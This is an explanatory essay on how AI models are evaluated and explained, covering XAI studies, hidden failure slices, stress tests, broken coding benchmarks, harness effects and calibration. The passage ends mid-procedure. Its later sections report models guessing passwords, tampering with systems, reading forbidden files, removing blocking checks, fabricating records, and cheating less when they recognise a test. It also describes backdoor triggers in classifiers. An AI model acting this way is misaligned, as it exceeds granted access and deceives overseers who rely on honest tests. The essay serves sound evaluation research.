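Charles River Analytics found problems in the agents it was trying to explain. The team trained one to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. The agent appeared to play cleverly, turning down a side path just before an enemy reached it. The researchers tried to explain such moves by changing the situation and checking what the agent would have done instead. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that they could not get sensible explanations, and spent a long time debugging the explanation software before they suspected the agent.

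They then removed some or all of the enemies, marked part of the board as already covered, or moved the player. The agent's score fell sharply in every case, even though removing enemies should make the game easier. The agent had memorised good actions for the situations it usually met instead of learning a general strategy. An explanation that it turned "to avoid the enemy" would have been plausible but false, and only changing the game revealed this.

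The team then compared three training algorithms on several games and simulations. Agents trained with any of them could do badly when the environment changed slightly, though to different degrees. In CoinRun, a game with many automatically generated versions, agents trained on 10,000 versions could handle 90% of new ones with PPO and 80% with DQN, the algorithm used to train the Amidar agent. More varied training helped, but some failures remained.

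### Trust ratings and the decision to use an agent

The team built an interface for users of the Amidar agent that focused on when the agent could be trusted. It showed the gap between the agent's estimate of its future score and the score it achieved, and how much the current state differed from anything in its training. It also marked in green or red how well the agent would have played after a small change to the board. However, the researchers had to finish the game to calculate the error in the agent's estimate, so a user could not have had that figure at the time of the decision.

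Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the interface on 18 people, some with the explanations and some without. The average trust rating was 3.32 out of 5 with explanations and 2.60 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). Users' ratings of how acceptable they found the system were significantly higher with explanations, at 4.02 compared with 2.67. In the abstract, the researchers nevertheless describe both differences as significant. The people with explanations also received more training on their interface, about 15 minutes compared with less than five for the others.

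A significant rise in trust, which a larger study might have found, would not have shown that users trusted the agent more appropriately. The agent was suited to boards like those it was trained on but not to many others, and users needed to tell these boards apart. Participants who had explanations were only slightly better at predicting how agents would perform in 36 game states. The questionnaire asked participants whether they could judge when to trust the agent, but they could be wrong about this.

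In the team's final study, participants could act on their understanding of an AI helper while playing a small StarCraft II game. They had to defend a base and could choose when to hand some of the work to the helper. The researchers had built hidden faults into the helper that made it perform poorly in about a third of the attacks. For instance, it might stop shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants first played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after studying explanations of its actions.

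Druce and colleagues report that the explanations improved both participants' mental models and their scores, and that they found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. Participants used the helper more when it would do well and less when it would do badly. Some moved their own troops to draw enemies away from the places where it failed. This is appropriate reliance, measured by what people did, and it is the closest of the programme's results to what DARPA had asked for. Druce and colleagues leave the full findings, including effect sizes, to another publication. The researchers had also written the faults as simple rules, which are easier to explain than most faults in a trained network.

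Participants did not give up their first impressions easily. Some saw a few failures, decided that the AI was "terrible" and were reluctant to use it again. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. The helper simply attacked the nearest enemy, but people thought it had plans and fears. The researchers had to get participants to read explanations aloud, reflect on them, and compare striking examples of good and bad play. They suggest that a simpler, more predictable AI may sometimes make a better teammate than a more capable one.

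Druce described further user studies, under a project called RELAX, in an interview reported in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025). He said explanations significantly improved users' mental models, their decisions about when to deploy an agent, and their trust in it. The report gives no figures, but the studies measured deployment decisions separately from trust.

### Birds, lungs, roads and backdoors

Several other teams found uses for explanations besides persuading people to trust a system. Berkeley's project included Guided Zoom (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018), which uses saliency maps to revise a network's answer. When a classifier confuses two similar species, the right one is often among its top few candidates. Guided Zoom finds the part of the photograph that supports each candidate and passes a close-up of it to a second network. The second network was trained on similar close-ups,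 taken from training images that the original classifier got right. If the evidence for the second candidate looks more typical of its species than the evidence for the first, the system may change its answer.

On a test of 200 bird species, this raised a standard network's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0%, which is about 160 more correct answers on some 6,000 photographs. A stronger network gained less, rising from 86.5% to 87.6%. Turek presents the method as evidence that explanation techniques can improve a model's performance, contrary to the trade-off DARPA had assumed. The result shows that saliency maps can be useful to a machine, but the improved system also had a second network and a closer view of the image, which might have raised accuracy regardless of what the maps revealed.

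Bargal and colleagues say that Guided Zoom checks whether a model has the right reasons for a prediction, meaning reasons similar to those behind its correct answers in training. A shortcut could pass this test, because if a pneumonia classifier relied on a metal token, the token would have appeared in many of the training X-rays it classified correctly.

Berkeley also developed a self-driving system that users can advise by giving it rules in ordinary language. The rules supply knowledge its training had missed, and the system changes how it drives. Turek reports that advice improved safety, and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The gain in safety matters more here, since people may trust a car more because it follows their rules, and the reported rise in trust does not show whether they could tell which roads it still drove badly on.

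Researchers at Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare on explanations for radiologists. Their network checked X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. To explain a classification, the system showed the radiologist other X-rays from the training data. It chose them using Bayesian Teaching, a method that simulates a learner and searches for examples that would lead that learner to the network's answer.

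*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) describes a test in which eight participants could reliably predict the network's classifications, even after the researchers allowed for the participants' own diagnoses. But their decisions about whether to certify the AI depended mainly on whether they agreed with it. This limits what the examples achieved, because a radiologist who accepts a yes-or-no answer only when it matches her own gains nothing from the network when it is right and she is wrong.

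Carnegie Mellon's tool was for inspecting classifiers before people depend on them. An attacker can poison a classifier by tampering with its training, so that it behaves normally until an image contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. With the tool, an inspector alters images until the classifier changes its answer, looks for a possible trigger in the alterations, then adds it to other images to see whether the classifier gets them wrong too. According to Turek, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. The team also found that an attacker did not need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned classifier.

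### Changes to the plan

DARPA had planned to compare the teams on common problems in the second phase. Gunning and colleagues say it soon seemed more valuable to explore a variety of approaches across many domains, so the common problems were never the basis of the evaluation. This let Rutgers study X-rays and Oregon State study strategy games, but nobody could say whether training examples explain a model better than reward bars do, because each team's results also depended on its task, users and model.

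The Naval Research Laboratory's evaluators, led by Eric Vorm, scored the design of the user studies. Their Explanation Scoring System covered the task, the choice of users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis, among other things. It gave teams a reason to run careful experiments, and Gunning and colleagues regard the importance of careful design as one of the programme's clearest lessons. A good score meant that a study was fit to detect an effect, not that the explanation it tested helped users.

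The psychologists' plan for a computational model of explanation proved too ambitious. They instead produced descriptive models of how people come to understand a system, which helped the teams design their studies. Without a model that made predictions, developers still had to test each new explanation on people. Gunning and colleagues call user studies the gold standard for assessing explanations. They also conclude that there is no universal solution, because different users need different explanations.

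The programme left behind the XAI Toolkit, a public collection of the teams' code, papers and reports, as DARPA had planned. The toolkit is for people who need to check how an AI system performs in real conditions.

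## When does a model fail despite a good test score, and how are such failures found?

After-Action Review for AI helped people find faults in an agent's individual decisions. A hospital deciding whether to buy the pneumonia network also needs to know how often the network will be wrong, and the usual evidence for that is a test score.

A test score is an estimate. If the network classifies 950 of 1,000 test films correctly, its accuracy on films of that kind is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. This margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of films, so halving it takes four times as many films. The calculation assumes the test films are independent draws from the same population as the films the radiologist will see, so the margin does not account for distribution shift.

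### How much a clean record proves

Some failures are so serious that evaluators hope to see none at all. Suppose a drone completes n test flights without a crash, and let q be the chance of a crash on any one flight. If the flights are independent, the probability of n clean flights in a row is (1 − q)^n. The highest crash rate that is still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

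(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

After 300 flights without a crash, the operator can claim a rate below 1 crash in 100 flights. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs 30,000 flights without a crash. If there is one crash in n flights, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 47,000 flights.

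This works only if the trials are independent. Thirty thousand decisions from ten flights do not count as thirty thousand trials, because the same weather and terrain affect every decision on a flight. The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 300 of the 30,000 flights were in fog, the operator can claim a crash rate below 1 in 10,000 for the whole mix, but only below 1 in 100 for fog.

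### A weak slice behind a good average

The same thing happens with accuracy. Suppose a test set of 10,000 films includes 500 from portable scanners, and the network does badly on those:

| | Films | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary films | 9,500 | 9,215 | 285 | 97% |
| Portable-scanner films | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| All films | 10,000 | 9,515 | 485 | 95.15% |

The network misreads two in five portable films, even though its overall score looks excellent. On a ward where half the films are portable, its accuracy would be 78.5%. Comparing versions by their overall scores can also hide a serious decline. A new version that gained one percentage point on ordinary films would get 95 more of them right, enough to offset a fall from 60% to 41% on portable films in the overall score.

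In this example somebody had recorded which scanner took each film, but often nobody records the property that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) points out that medical labels are coarse. A single "lung cancer" label covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edges, and a network can be good at one kind and poor at another. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

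The researchers measured the problem in three ways. Experts can add finer labels to the test set, a reviewer can look for a pattern in the errors, or an algorithm can group similar films without extra labels. Even simple grouping algorithms helped identify subsets where the model performed poorly, which suggested that part of the search could be automated.

### Searching for weak slices

The easiest way to look for such failures is to split the test results by details a hospital already records, such as age, sex, scanner or site, and compare the scores. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes this as the standard approach in medicine, but one that cannot detect failures caused by image properties missing from clinical logs. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the records developers can most easily get do not always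 match the failures that matter to patients, and proposes a way to expose hidden subgroups when the relevant records are missing.

Small slices also make accuracy hard to estimate. If the network gets 12 of 20 films right, its true accuracy on that slice could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Checking more slices produces more false alarms. With a 5% significance threshold, an evaluator who checks 100 slices should expect about five to look weak by chance, even if the network is equally good on all of them.

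Automatic slice discovery starts from the errors instead. In the table above, portable films make up 5% of the films but 41% of the errors, so an algorithm that compares films for similarity should find errors concentrated among the portable ones. Typically, another network or the model itself converts each film into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar films. The algorithm groups the films by their embeddings and errors, and a person looks at each group and tries to name what its members have in common. Developers need films the model has not trained on because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes, deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, leaving few errors to group.

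The same paper requires two things of an error slice S. The expected loss has to be higher inside the slice than overall by some margin ε,

E[loss | S] > E[loss] + ε,

and the slice has to be as coherent as possible. Without the second condition the problem would be trivial. The set of all misclassified films has an error rate of 100%, but it teaches nobody where the next error will be. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) makes this point about any random subset of errors.

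*Domino* (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022), an influential method, uses embeddings from networks trained on images and text together to match a group of images to a description in words. It looks for groups that correspond to a concept a domain expert would recognise. A good description can still mislead. Suppose the algorithm returns a group of 24 portable films, of which the network misread 20. The algorithm chose this group partly because it contained many errors, so the group does not show how well the network reads portable films in general. The hospital may have 500 portable films, and the network may read 475 of them correctly.

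*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites research by Johnson and colleagues, which found that models that did badly on a discovered slice often did not do badly on the complete slice for the same concept. A discovered slice is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. To test it, evaluators need to collect every case that fits the slice's description, including those the model got right, and measure performance again. The 2024 paper offers a tool for this.

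Slice discovery can also miss a weakness because of the embedding used to group the films. Training encourages a deep network to ignore variation that it treats as irrelevant to the task, such as how a technician took the film. If the evaluator uses the network's own embedding, two films that differ only in this way may have almost identical embeddings. The 2026 X-ray paper calls this a paradox, because the method depends on distinctions that the network has learned to discard. It analyses the films' spectral content instead. Changing the embedding cannot reveal a weakness on a kind of film that the test set does not contain.

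### Tests that change one property

Evaluators can create the missing cases themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from software engineering. It has three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one ability, with known answers. For a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, it could consist of short sentences with a negation, such as "the food was not good".
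- An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, such as the name of the city in a review, and checks that the answer stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer a particular way. Adding "I hated it" should not make a review more positive.

The second and third kinds compare the model's answers before and after a change, so they need no labels and are easy to run on large amounts of ordinary data. CheckList exposed weaknesses in commercial language software, including in its handling of negation, that ordinary accuracy tests might have missed. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) applied this style of testing to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

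For X-rays, an evaluator could test invariance by adding a metal token to the corner of the film, or test direction by enlarging a cloudy patch. Passing an invariance test does not mean the answers are right, because a program that reports "no pneumonia" for every film would pass every such test. The tests also cover only properties that somebody thought to vary, and the failure rate on invented cases does not estimate the failure rate in the hospital, where those cases may be rare.

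### Models that tie on the test

A stress test changes the conditions more broadly, such as by using films from a new type of scanner. Charles River Analytics ran one when it removed the enemies from Amidar. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) used stress tests to compare models that scored about the same on ordinary tests. They trained several versions of each model, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines things like the network's initial weights. The models processed images, medical scans, language and electronic health records, and their training procedures were of the standard companies use in their products.

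Versions of a model that performed equally well on held-out data behaved differently in stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the training data and test score do not determine which of many equally high-scoring models the training procedure will produce. One version may have learned to recognise cloudy lungs while another may depend more on the scanner, and which one the developers ship can be a matter of luck.

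If films from the new scanner were simply harder to read, all versions should lose similar amounts of accuracy. When some lose much more than others, at least some of the loss comes from the particular model and was avoidable. The findings also suggested that developers could choose versions that lose less accuracy without lowering the ordinary test score. Because versions vary, the hospital cannot rely on a stress test of one trained network to judge another trained on the same data.

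Researchers have since applied such stress tests to medical imaging, language and clinical prediction, according to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025). That paper studies prostate cancer models and tries to narrow the choice between equally accurate ones by building in clinicians' experience. A stress test finds only the weaknesses that appear under the conditions the evaluator chose.

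### Automated searches of language models

A pneumonia network does one task on one kind of image, but a large language model, which is a network trained on large amounts of text, can be given almost any request. Evaluators therefore have no complete list of slices to test and no obvious population of cases to sample. Choosing test cases is even harder for agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. Developers now use language models to search for failures in other language models.

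Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one such search in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests and risks published with the model. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on each model under study, using about 2,100 scenario descriptions, mostly written by hand. In each session, an investigator model simulated users and tools, monitored the target model's responses, and could rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scored the target's behaviour on several dozen dimensions.

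The 3/n rule does not apply here because Anthropic chose the scenarios to provoke failures. If 4,100 independent trials from ordinary use had all run without a failure, the rule would give an upper limit of about 1 failure in 1,400. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, and lists several gaps in coverage, including very long tasks, languages other than English, and groups of models working together.

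Early in training, manual review of Anthropic's training tasks showed that some tasks in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface rewarded destructive actions. A few presented a login screen without giving the model a password, which encouraged it to guess common ones. Anthropic then built a test around login screens, using software environments that had not shown this problem in training. All its production models tried to guess the login in every trial, and Mythos 5.1 also tampered more seriously with the computer in about 20% of trials.

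Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment in the training mix. It found that around half either encouraged reward hacking (collecting a reward in a way the developers did not intend) or gave the model an accessible opportunity for it. Anthropic temporarily removed these environments from future training. Earlier checks had missed the problems partly because Anthropic had run them with less capable models, which could not find some of the hacks, and partly because it had not rechecked older environments after improving its checks.

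The login test is an example of a hidden slice. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training, a classifier that counted only clear-cut cases flagged misuse of credentials in 0.43% of episodes. The misuse happened every time in the situation that triggered it. The two figures use different definitions, so the gap between them is only approximate, but someone who saw only the first could easily have concluded that the problem was negligible.

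Other failures are rare even in situations that can trigger them. An outside partner found that in one of thousands of trials, Claude Fable 5.1, a related model, had exploited a weakness in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. If a failure occurs once in 3,000 trials, a test of 300 trials will miss it about 90% of the time. Once the partner knew what to look for, it searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same.

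OpenAI also gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to look for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. These findings are evidence that such failures occur, but we can't tell how common they are without the number of attempts.

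Automated judges can also share the weaknesses of the models they judge. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1, both the judge and the investigators were versions of an earlier Claude model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier audit, warns that agreement between evaluators from the same model family may reflect shared assumptions. People can check for this by grading a sample of the transcripts themselves, including some that the judge rated harmless.

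### Broken test items

The examples so far have assumed that the answer key is correct. If 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a network that gives every correct answer scores 97%, and one that scores 100% has learned to reproduce the mistakes. This problem has been much worse in coding tests for language models.

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks built from real changes to software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a change, then has to write code that passes tests it cannot see. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because models had increasingly seen its contents in training. It recommended another version, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

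In July OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after an audit of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code for each one, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

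Some hidden tests required details that the description did not mention, so they rejected working code. Some descriptions left out requirements or misled the model. Other tests checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. This last fault raises scores, while the others tend to lower them, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct a published score.

The top-scoring model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It could have passed some of these because the tests were weak, because it guessed an unstated requirement correctly, or because it had memorized the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding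 that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI's reviewers studied only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they would not have found faults in the other 445. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That estimate is lower, but it leaves out broken tasks that are too easy to pass.

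Sometimes a fault in a test has little effect on the score. When Anthropic improved its checks on BrowseComp, a test in which models search the web for hard-to-find facts, it flagged 11 answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning the affected items is the best way to measure how much a fault matters, and it usually takes little work compared with building a new benchmark.

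### The software around the model

A language model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier conversation it can see. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can change a score. It consists of simple games, all solvable by people, that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

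ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI designed for the model, which preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
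|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness made more difference than any change in how much the model reasoned. The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered an explanation for a similar gap with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC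 Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this explanation.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do in a product that uses the same features. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

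A company that plans to use a model therefore needs a score from the harness it will run, with the same tools and settings, on tasks that resemble its own. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Models that recognise a test

A sound test with the right harness can still mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness". An early study by Needham and colleagues asked nine models to classify 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. All the models labelled transcripts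 as tests too often.

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states during the automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

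Counting how often a model mentions being tested is easier but less informative. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised as many and mentioned them less often. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that models may notice tests more often than researchers can detect, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

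Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by telling it that it is being tested and keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task on which they could cheat, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measured behaviour. The line cut cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and the author calls the result tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

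In a larger experiment, Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models a rule to follow and asked them to choose between two responses to everyday dilemmas. They varied whether the prompt suggested that anyone would monitor the answers. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports that compliance with the rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. None of the ten was among the most capable models of 2026, and choosing between two written options is very different from doing a job.

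In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six OpenAI models they studied did worse on a test of whether agents respect warnings than in similar situations from real use. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases but only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

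The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. Infobae reports that models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick. These figures alone cannot establish the cause, since the cases that led to wrong guesses may also have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment, in which telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised their success rate substantially and telling them the wrong one lowered it substantially.

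Evaluators therefore cannot correct a test score by assuming that a model always looks better when it recognizes a test. They can try to make tests more realistic, but in *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI warns that more capable models more easily notice inconsistent tool outputs and artificial data, so a test environment that convinced one generation may not convince the next. The company combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring of real use.

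OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between tests and real use. Hsu and Arnesen could match their test cases to real ones only approximately, and the comparison requires records of a model that people already use. Before release, a developer has to rely on use by its own staff or on results from earlier models, and much can change from one version to the next, as it did between the two Fable models.

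## Can a model signal when it is likely to be wrong?

The hospital can test how often the pneumonia network misreads portable films, but the radiologist reading a single film needs to know whether the network is wrong about that one. If the network's output were a good estimate of the chance that its answer is right, she could accept the confident answers and spend her time on the others. This is why DARPA wanted systems to convey their confidence.

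### Calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. If the network outputs 0.95 for pneumonia, its answer is "pneumonia" with 95% confidence. If it outputs 0.30, its answer is "no pneumonia" with 70% confidence. The model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence p, a share p of its answers are right:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Out of 100 answers with 80% confidence, for example, about 80 should be right. To check this, developers sort test answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

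ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|, summed over the bins m

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total, and acc_m and conf_m are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose the network classifies 1,000 films, and its answers fall into two bins:

| Films | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.08 |

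The ECE is 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11. The network is overconfident in both bins, but far more so in the second, where its answers are no more accurate than a coin flip.

A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users find its errors. This network is right on 740 of the 1,000 films. If it reported 74% confidence for every film, its ECE would be zero, but the radiologist could not tell which films to check. Evaluators therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, commonly with the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is constant, 1 when separation is perfect, and about 0.75 for the network in the table. Like accuracy, the ECE can also hide a weak slice, because overconfidence on portable films can cancel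 out underconfidence on ordinary ones within the same bin.

Early neural networks were often well calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer, more accurate networks were not. On a test using small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network with a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. The researchers suggest that this happens because a large network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident about them. That confidence carries over to new images, where the network makes more mistakes. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

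### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also found a simple remedy. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score called a logit for each possible answer, then converts the logits z_1, z_2 and so on into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

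Developers choose T after training, with the network's weights fixed:

1. They run the network on labelled films that it did not train on, and record the logits.
2. They pick a value of T and compute the probabilities.
3. They take the negative logarithm of the probability given to each film's correct label and average these over the films. The average is high if the network was confident and wrong.
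4. They try other values of T, keep the one with the lowest average, and use it for every new film.

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For the 1,000 films in the table, the best temperature is about 1.5. It reduces 95% confidence to 87%, 70% confidence to 64%, and the ECE from 0.11 to 0.07. A single temperature cannot correct both bins, because the 95% confidence should fall only slightly while the 70% confidence should fall to 50%.

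Real networks are often miscalibrated in a more uniform way. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A much more flexible method, which fitted a matrix of numbers, overfitted the calibration data and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

Dividing the logits by T does not change which one is largest, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same. When there are only two possible answers, the films also stay in the same order when ranked by confidence. Confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a film with a larger gap than another still has a larger gap after division, so the radiologist would find the same 400 films at the bottom of the list.

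With three or more possible answers, changing the temperature can reverse which of two films has the higher confidence. Suppose one film has logits of 2, 0 and −20, and another has 3, 0 and 0. Their confidence is 88% and 91% at a temperature of 1, but 73% and 69% at a temperature of 2. The second film loses more because it has two plausible alternatives, which both gain probability as the temperature rises. This reordering is a side effect, since developers choose the temperature to improve the probabilities, not the ranking.

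The temperature also depends on the films used to choose it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse under distribution shift. After the hospital buys a new scanner, the network may make more errors without becoming less confident, and the old temperature will not correct for that.

### What abstention buys

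The simplest way to use confidence is to let the network abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage then measures the share of films the network answers, and selective risk measures its error rate on those films.

In the example, the network answers all 1,000 films and gets 260 wrong, an error rate of 26%. If it answers only the 600 films with 95% confidence, it gets 60 wrong, so the error rate falls to 10% at a coverage of 60%. A risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off for every confidence threshold. With a useful confidence signal, the curve falls steeply as coverage shrinks, while a signal unrelated to correctness gives a flat line at 26%.

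*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. Developers can set a maximum error rate and have the model answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make the error rate as low as possible. Geifman and El-Yaniv took the first approach in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. By letting the network abstain, they could guarantee an error rate of no more than 2% with 99.9% probability, while it still answered almost 60% of the test images. The guarantee depends on new images coming from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

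The benefit to patients depends on what happens to the other 400 films. If the radiologist reads them herself and gets 85% right, she and the network together make 540 + 340 = 880 right decisions, compared with 740 for the network alone. But films that are hard for the network may also be hard for her. If she gets only half of them right, the total is still 740, despite her extra work. Abstention also doesn't correct the 60 confident errors, and she is less likely to catch them if she no longer looks at those films.

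### Conformal prediction

Calibration describes how a model did on past data, while conformal prediction gives a guarantee about new cases, even if the model's probabilities are poor. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, which is larger when the model's uncertainty is higher. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits the method to decades of work by Vovk and collaborators.

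In split conformal prediction, the hospital sets aside some labelled films for calibration. With 999 of these and a target of 90%, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on each film and compute a score, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. A high score means the network did badly.
2. Sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.80.
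3. For a new film, compute the score each possible label would have if it were correct.
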